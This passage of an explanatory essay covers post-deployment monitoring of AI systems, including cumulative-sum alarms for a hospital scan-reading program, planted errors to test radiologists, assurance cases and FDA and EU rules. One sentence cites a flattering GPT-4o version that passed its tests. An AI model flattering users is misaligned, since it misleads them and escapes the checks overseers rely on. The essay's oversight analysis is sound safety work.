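Virginia's avoidance metric might then work against the system. A vehicle that avoids ground where the detector is weak, such as a swamp, collects hardly any examples from it, so retraining would leave the detector weak there. The avoidance ratio would look excellent until the vehicle had to cross that ground. Operators would rarely see the detector fail and might come to trust it everywhere.

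## Keeping an assessment valid after deployment

An acceptance test covers only the conditions the testers chose and the users they had at the time, so it can miss a weakness, just as a vehicle's poor performance in swamps can go unnoticed if it avoids them.

According to *Developing AI Trust* (2024), the US Army's tests of the Patriot missile system before the 2003 invasion of Iraq included tens of passes by live aircraft and hundreds of simulated flight paths. Friendly aircraft then flew tens of thousands of sorties, many with features that the tests had lacked. Patriot crews shot down two of these aircraft, killing three people. The crews had the time and authority to stop both engagements, but their training had taught them to trust the system, and its earlier successes had increased confidence in it. More varied tests might have exposed the system's mistake, but someone would also have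 had to check whether the crews still questioned its output.

### From one test to lifelong testing

According to *Test and Evaluation for Artificial Intelligence* (Freeman, 2020), once AI becomes part of a larger system, testers need decisions they can test, repeat and audit, and they have to understand how the system fails. They also need "AI assurance", which is certification that an algorithm works as intended and contains no vulnerabilities, deliberate or accidental.

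In INCOSE's 2026 issue on AI, Tyler Cody and Peter Beling describe how engineers' approach to testing changed. In 2020, engineers were still learning to treat a trained model as a working part of a system. By 2023, SERC's roadmap listed testing as a continuum, and by 2024 its workshop report described the purpose of testing as predicting performance in a changing environment rather than checking fixed requirements. The US defence department's Chief Digital & Artificial Intelligence Office now asks for monitoring and validation throughout a system's operational life.

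*Developing AI Trust* explains that testers could reasonably stop testing a traditional system at a fixed point because they assumed it would change only slowly, mostly through wear. An AI system can change much faster, and it may change in only one setting.

Cody and Beling expect testing to expand again by 2030, as AI writes more of the requirements, code and tests for new systems. Testers would then have to assess the process that produces these as well as the finished product. If the hospital's vendor used one AI assistant to write both the retraining software and its tests, the same misunderstanding could end up in both, and the faulty software would pass. The article is a forecast and includes no procedure for dealing with this, or weekly measurements for a hospital to take.

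### An alarm for the machine

Suppose the program normally gets 6 per cent of scans wrong, and the hospital wants to know quickly if that doubles to 12 per cent. It could use a cumulative-sum chart, a method factories have used since the 1950s to detect when a production line starts to go wrong.

The hospital keeps a running score. An error adds

ln(0.12/0.06) = 0.693,

and a correct reading subtracts

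ln(0.94/0.88) = 0.066.

The score never goes below zero, and the alarm sounds when it reaches 4. The amount added for an error and the amount subtracted for a correct reading reflect how strongly each result supports an error rate of 12 per cent over one of 6 per cent. An error is twice as likely at the higher rate, so it raises the score a lot. A correct reading is only slightly less likely at that rate, so it lowers the score a little, and it takes ten or eleven correct readings to cancel one error.

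If the error rate does rise to 12 per cent, the score changes on an average scan by

0.12 × 0.693 − 0.88 × 0.066 ≈ 0.025.

At that pace it takes roughly 160 scans to climb from zero to 4. The average wait is a little shorter, about 130 scans, because the score can't go below zero during a lucky run. If the program reads 1,000 scans a week and the hospital learns the right answers at once, the alarm will sound within about a day.

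At the normal error rate of 6 per cent, the score tends to fall and stays near zero most of the time. But errors sometimes cluster by chance, which can set off the alarm even though nothing has changed. A higher threshold makes these false alarms rarer.

| Alarm threshold | Average wait after errors double | Average gap between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 130 scans | 3,200 scans |
| 6 | 210 scans | 25,000 scans |

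With a threshold of 4, the hospital would have a false alarm about every three weeks. With 6, it would have about two a year, and would notice a real doubling only 80 scans later. For this program, the higher threshold seems clearly better.

The alarm works best for the change it was set up to find. The score tends to rise only when the error rate is above about 9 per cent, so an increase from 6 to 8 per cent could go unnoticed for a long time. An overall score can also miss a decline in accuracy near the collarbone if the program has improved elsewhere. The hospital could keep separate scores for twenty kinds of scan, but if each kind has only 50 scans a week, a doubling of the error rate would take almost three weeks to show. These charts are also of little use for failures as rare as 1 in 10,000. For those, the hospital needs the long failure-free records that the bound of 3/n requires.

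Each update also needs a new baseline error rate. If a new version normally errs on 3 per cent of scans, an alarm designed to detect a rise from 6 to 12 per cent would probably miss a doubling to 6 per cent.

### When the right answer comes late

These waiting times assume that someone promptly learns whether each reading was right. If the hospital finds out only a year later, the alarm will also be a year late. At 1,000 scans a week, a rise in the error rate from 6 to 12 per cent means 60 extra errors a week, or more than 3,000 by the time the alarm sounds. The radiologist would catch some of them. By then, the hospital would probably have replaced the faulty version and trained its successors on labels collected while it was in use.

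Missing answers are a more serious problem than late ones. If the program and the radiologist both miss a tumour, the hospital may record a correct reading and subtract 0.066. The score could therefore fall as the two come to miss more of the same tumours.

The hospital can reduce this problem by choosing 50 scans a week at random and having two specialists read them without seeing the program's marks or the radiologist's report. The hospital would then collect the 130 results needed to detect a doubling in almost three weeks instead of a year. The choice has to be random because the scans that worried the radiologist are the ones she still reads carefully. The specialists will still miss some tumours, so later diagnoses remain a useful check on their readings.

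The hospital can track some warning signs without knowing the correct reading of each scan. These include how many scans come from each scanner, how bright the images are and how often the program marks something. A new scanner would show up on its first day. The hospital can't tell from these signs whether accuracy has changed, since the program may read the new images well, or get worse at reading images that look the same as before. The signs are most useful for deciding where to add specialist readings.

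### Checking what the radiologist still catches

The easiest way to monitor the radiologist is to record how often she overrules the program. Jimmie McEver, also writing in INCOSE's 2026 issue, recommends this in an example about aircraft or vehicle maintenance, where an AI system ranks repairs and a fleet manager can override the ranking. The organisation logs the overrides because a pattern in them may show that the system's assumptions no longer hold.

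That is good advice when the manager's judgement stays constant. If that judgement changes too, the override rate can look normal while the risk grows.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Program errs | 6% of scans | 12% of scans |
| Radiologist catches | 60% of the errors | 30% of the errors |
| She overrules a right answer | 1% of the time | 1% of the time |
| Total overrides | 4.5% of scans | 4.5% of scans |
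| Errors that get past her | 2.4% of scans | 8.4% of scans |

The hospital can separate the two changes by planting errors. It takes old scans with confirmed results, adds wrong marks or removes right ones, and mixes the scans into her ordinary work. Airport security uses a similar method called threat image projection, in which software inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags and records whether the screener notices.

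The cumulative-sum method works here as well. Suppose she normally misses 20 per cent of the program's errors and the hospital wants to know if that doubles to 40. Each planted error she misses adds 0.693 to her score, and each one she catches subtracts 0.288. If her miss rate doubles, the score reaches 4 after about 33 planted errors on average, or about seven weeks at five a week. The hospital can detect the change this way with far fewer errors than it would need to estimate her miss rate exactly.

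The planted errors have to be as hard to spot as real ones, so the best material is probably the current version's mistakes on archived scans, including tumours it missed. The hospital should also include scans that the program read correctly, to check whether she has started overruling correct readings more often.

Testing may also change her behaviour. Planted errors mean she sees more mistakes than usual, so she may check more carefully. If the hospital shows her the right answer as soon as she finishes each test scan, she gets the prompt feedback her ordinary work lacks and may learn where the new version fails. That is good for patients, but her results on test scans will then be better than those of a reader who never had them.

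Some radiologists will object to the surveillance. McEver says that the organisation in the maintenance example logs overrides to learn about the model, not because it distrusts the manager. A hospital would have to act on the same principle. If it used the results to discipline radiologists, they would have a reason to look for the test scans instead of tumours. The hospital would also have to keep every test scan out of patients' records and out of the data for the next retraining.

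### A safety argument with live indicators

If the hospital wrote its safety argument, or assurance case, when it bought the program and never updated that argument, it would soon be out of date, because the program and the people using it both change as they learn from each other.

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as driverless vehicles, requires the developer to attach measurable indicators to the claims in the safety case and to keep measuring them after release. If an indicator crosses its threshold, the claim no longer holds, even if nobody has been hurt. The developer must then find out why and either fix the product or revise the safety argument.

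For the hospital, part of such a case might look like this.

| Claim | Indicator | If the indicator crosses its threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The program errs on no more than 6 per cent of scans | Cumulative score from the specialists' random readings | Examine the recent errors, then restrict the program or restore the old version |
| Each reader catches at least four errors in five | Cumulative score from planted errors | Add a second reader and go through the missed cases together |
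| Today's scans resemble those in the acceptance test | Share of scans from equipment the test left out | Hide the marks on those scans until someone has tested them |
| Careless deletions don't become labels | Share of deletions that a second reader has confirmed | Postpone retraining |
| The hospital would notice a doubling of errors within three weeks | Number of specialist readings completed each week | Treat the first claim as unsupported |

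The last row is easy to forget. A busy department may let the specialist readings lapse, and without them the alarm will not go off.

UL 4600 is mainly for products that operate without a human supervisor, so the hospital would have to write its own claims about its radiologists. The method also can't help with a claim that nobody thought to make. A hazard analysis such as STPA is a good source of claims because it identifies unsafe actions and missing feedback.

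Cody and Beling suggest that engineers link more kinds of evidence in a similar way, by connecting test results, the origin of the data, the rules for adaptation and measurements of trust to a model of the whole system. They argue that a "model card", a short summary of what a model can do, is too limited for many high-consequence systems. Linking the evidence lets someone who changes the retraining data see which safety claims depended on the old data.

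### Deciding beforehand what an alarm will do

The hospital should decide how it will respond before an alarm sounds, because the people who installed an update will be tempted to explain away early signs of trouble. McEver argues that a decision to rely on AI is a decision about authority. Even for a fully qualified surgeon, the hospital decides which operations she can do alone, which need a second opinion and what would trigger a review. The hospital could set similar limits for the program and withdraw permissions one at a time.

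A *restriction* is the mildest response. If errors increase near the collarbone, the hospital can hide the program's marks there and leave them on elsewhere. McEver's maintenance system uses another kind of restriction. A person normally just monitors the model's recommendations, but has to approve each one when the model's confidence falls below a threshold. This is useful, but a model can be confident and wrong, so the hospital shouldn't make low confidence the only trigger for a restriction.

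A *rollback* restores an earlier version of the program. It makes sense if errors increase soon after an update, but it doesn't restore the radiologist's earlier habits. After two months with the new version, she will be searching where that version fails, and she will have to adjust again if the old one returns. If the program is unchanged and she has begun to miss more of its errors, a rollback could make things worse.

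A *reassessment* means testing the program and its readers together again. The hospital could require one after any update that changes where many of the errors occur, after a change in who reads which scans, and at least once a year even if nobody has changed anything.

McEver adds that people have to practise these changes of authority. A rehearsal that leaves out the hard parts produces false confidence. The hospital could switch the program off for one morning a month, which would also show how well its radiologists read without it.

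### How regulators treat a system that keeps learning

In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of a medical device. A law passed in December 2022 lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve planned changes in advance. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends submitting a list of specific changes, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of the risks and benefits of each change and of all the changes together. The 2025 edition keeps this structure, and Healthcare Dive reports that the agency has authorised such plans through all three of its main routes to market.

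The 2024 guidance gives the hypothetical example of software that warns intensive-care staff when a patient becomes unstable. Under its plan, the manufacturer can retrain the software to reduce false alarms, as long as it still detects nearly as many real emergencies as the original version. A version that passes these tests can go to hospitals without further authorisation. In one scenario, the retrained software can also predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer would need new authorisation to claim this ability, because the plan didn't include it.

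Several of the guidance's recommendations would help with co-learning. Manufacturers should compare each new version with both the original and the most recent one, which makes it harder for many small losses to add up unnoticed. A manufacturer that can't resolve a version's test failure should record the failure and withhold the change. For software that updates automatically, the guidance suggests setting limits on how far the updates can go. It also includes the question of whether there will be criteria for restoring an earlier version.

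FDA also asks how manufacturers will tell users about changes and train them, and whether tests on stored data are enough or users need to try the new version. It also asks whether mistakes in the reference answers could coincide with the software's own mistakes. This is especially relevant to the hospital, because the mistakes coincide when the program learns from careless deletions and the hospital then grades it against them. But the plan deals with changes to the device. If the radiologist stops checking part of the lung and nobody changes the program, the plan doesn't require a new test. The manufacturer might learn of the problem only from its general monitoring of misdiagnoses.

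The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, treats planned changes similarly. After a "substantial modification", a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the law's requirements. Such a modification is a change that the provider didn't plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Under Article 43, changes in a system that continues to learn don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined and documented them in advance. Article 25 gives the provider's duties to anyone else who makes a substantial modification, so a hospital that retrains a high-risk program beyond the vendor's plan could take on the vendor's legal responsibilities.

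The Act comes closer than the FDA's guidance to describing the loop between person and machine. Article 15 requires developers of systems that keep learning to reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. Article 14 requires a design that helps overseers remain aware that they may rely on the system too much. However, a radiologist who is aware of that tendency can still miss errors, and neither article requires anyone to measure how many she misses.

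Articles 14 and 15 don't apply yet. According to Cooley (2026), an amending regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk rules were due to start. Leaseurope (2026) gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. The later date would probably apply to a program that the law treats as a medical device.

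The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers models that developers train beforehand and freeze for approval, and excludes learning in operation. The agency does ask applicants to collect data in service and check that the assumptions behind their safety assessment still hold. The paper also sets detailed objectives for how people and AI should work together.

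Aviation also tests people frequently, which the other two fields do not. European airline pilots have to pass a proficiency check about every six months, whether or not the aircraft has changed. These checks don't specifically measure how well a pilot catches an AI system's errors, but that could easily be added. Medicine has no equally frequent test for radiologists who work with AI, which is a good reason to use planted errors there.

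| | Planned changes to the machine | Learning in service | Changes in the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA change control plans | Allowed without new authorisation if they follow the approved plan | Possible, preferably within set boundaries | Notices and training after updates; no required test of what users catch |
| EU AI Act | No new assessment if the provider planned and documented them | Allowed; providers must address feedback loops | Overseers must be able to stay aware of over-reliance; no required measurement |
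| European aviation guidance | Developers need approval for a fixed model | Outside the scope of the 2024 paper | Design objectives for teamwork; separate regular checks of pilots |

Generative AI will make all of these rules harder to apply. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) summarises an August 2026 FDA discussion paper, which doesn't set policy. Generative AI devices can change through their underlying model, their prompts, the documents they retrieve, their guardrails or their interface. The National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that a manufacturer may have to monitor another company's foundation model as well as its own. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that two tools that draft chest X-ray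 reports received the FDA's "breakthrough" status this year, which speeds up development and review but isn't approval. A hospital would find it harder to count errors in a draft report than in a set of marks, because an accurate sentence can still omit something important.

### Cost, alarm fatigue and changes nobody foresaw

Lifelong testing takes a lot of clinicians' time. If two specialists each spend six minutes on 50 randomly chosen scans a week, they spend ten hours in total. If a radiologist who reads 100 scans a week also gets five planted errors, hidden among fifteen ordinary archived scans, one in six of the scans she reads is a test, and patients may wait longer for their results.

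The hospital can test less if it accepts less detailed answers. With ten radiologists and one planted error each per week, it would notice a department-wide doubling of missed errors in three to four weeks. That would reveal an update that had confused everyone, but it could easily miss one person's decline. The hospital could therefore test everyone lightly all year and more heavily in the weeks after an update. Retraining the system less often would reduce testing even more, because each version needs its own tests. The hospital probably shouldn't install new versions more often than it can test them.

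People also stop responding to alarms that are usually false. A higher threshold helps, as the earlier figures show, but only if the hospital doesn't keep adding charts. Separate charts for each reader, scanner, type of scan and age group would count the same scans several times and multiply the false alarms. The first response to an alarm should also cause little disruption. Staff can tolerate a false alarm every few months if it means someone spends half an hour reviewing the last twenty errors, but if every alarm shuts down the program, they will soon look for reasons to raise the threshold.

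The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that a poorly calibrated regulatory framework could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. The Chamber represents device manufacturers, who have an interest in lighter rules, but it says that a framework could be wrong "in either direction". Delay can harm patients if the new version finds tumours that the old one misses. Avoiding that delay is the best argument for approving plans in advance, since a manufacturer with an approved plan can release a tested improvement without another review.

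Changes to a learning system are hard to approve in advance because the point of learning is to find what the designers didn't expect. The usual solution is for the regulator to approve limits and tests rather than the exact result. The FDA doesn't need to know what weights a retrained model will have if it knows which tests the model must pass. This works for properties that someone has thought to measure, but a change control plan with the tests that OpenAI used would have let its flattering version of GPT-4o through.

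The FDA is considering a further compromise for generative AI, according to Mondaq, in which it might accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before approval in return for more monitoring afterwards. That could be reasonable for a tool whose mistakes become obvious within days and do little lasting harm. It would be a bad compromise for a program that reads cancer scans if the hospital waits a year to learn which readings were right, because patients would bear the extra risk before the monitoring could detect it. The manufacturer should first have to show how soon its monitoring would detect a doubling of errors, including errors the radiologist no longer catches.
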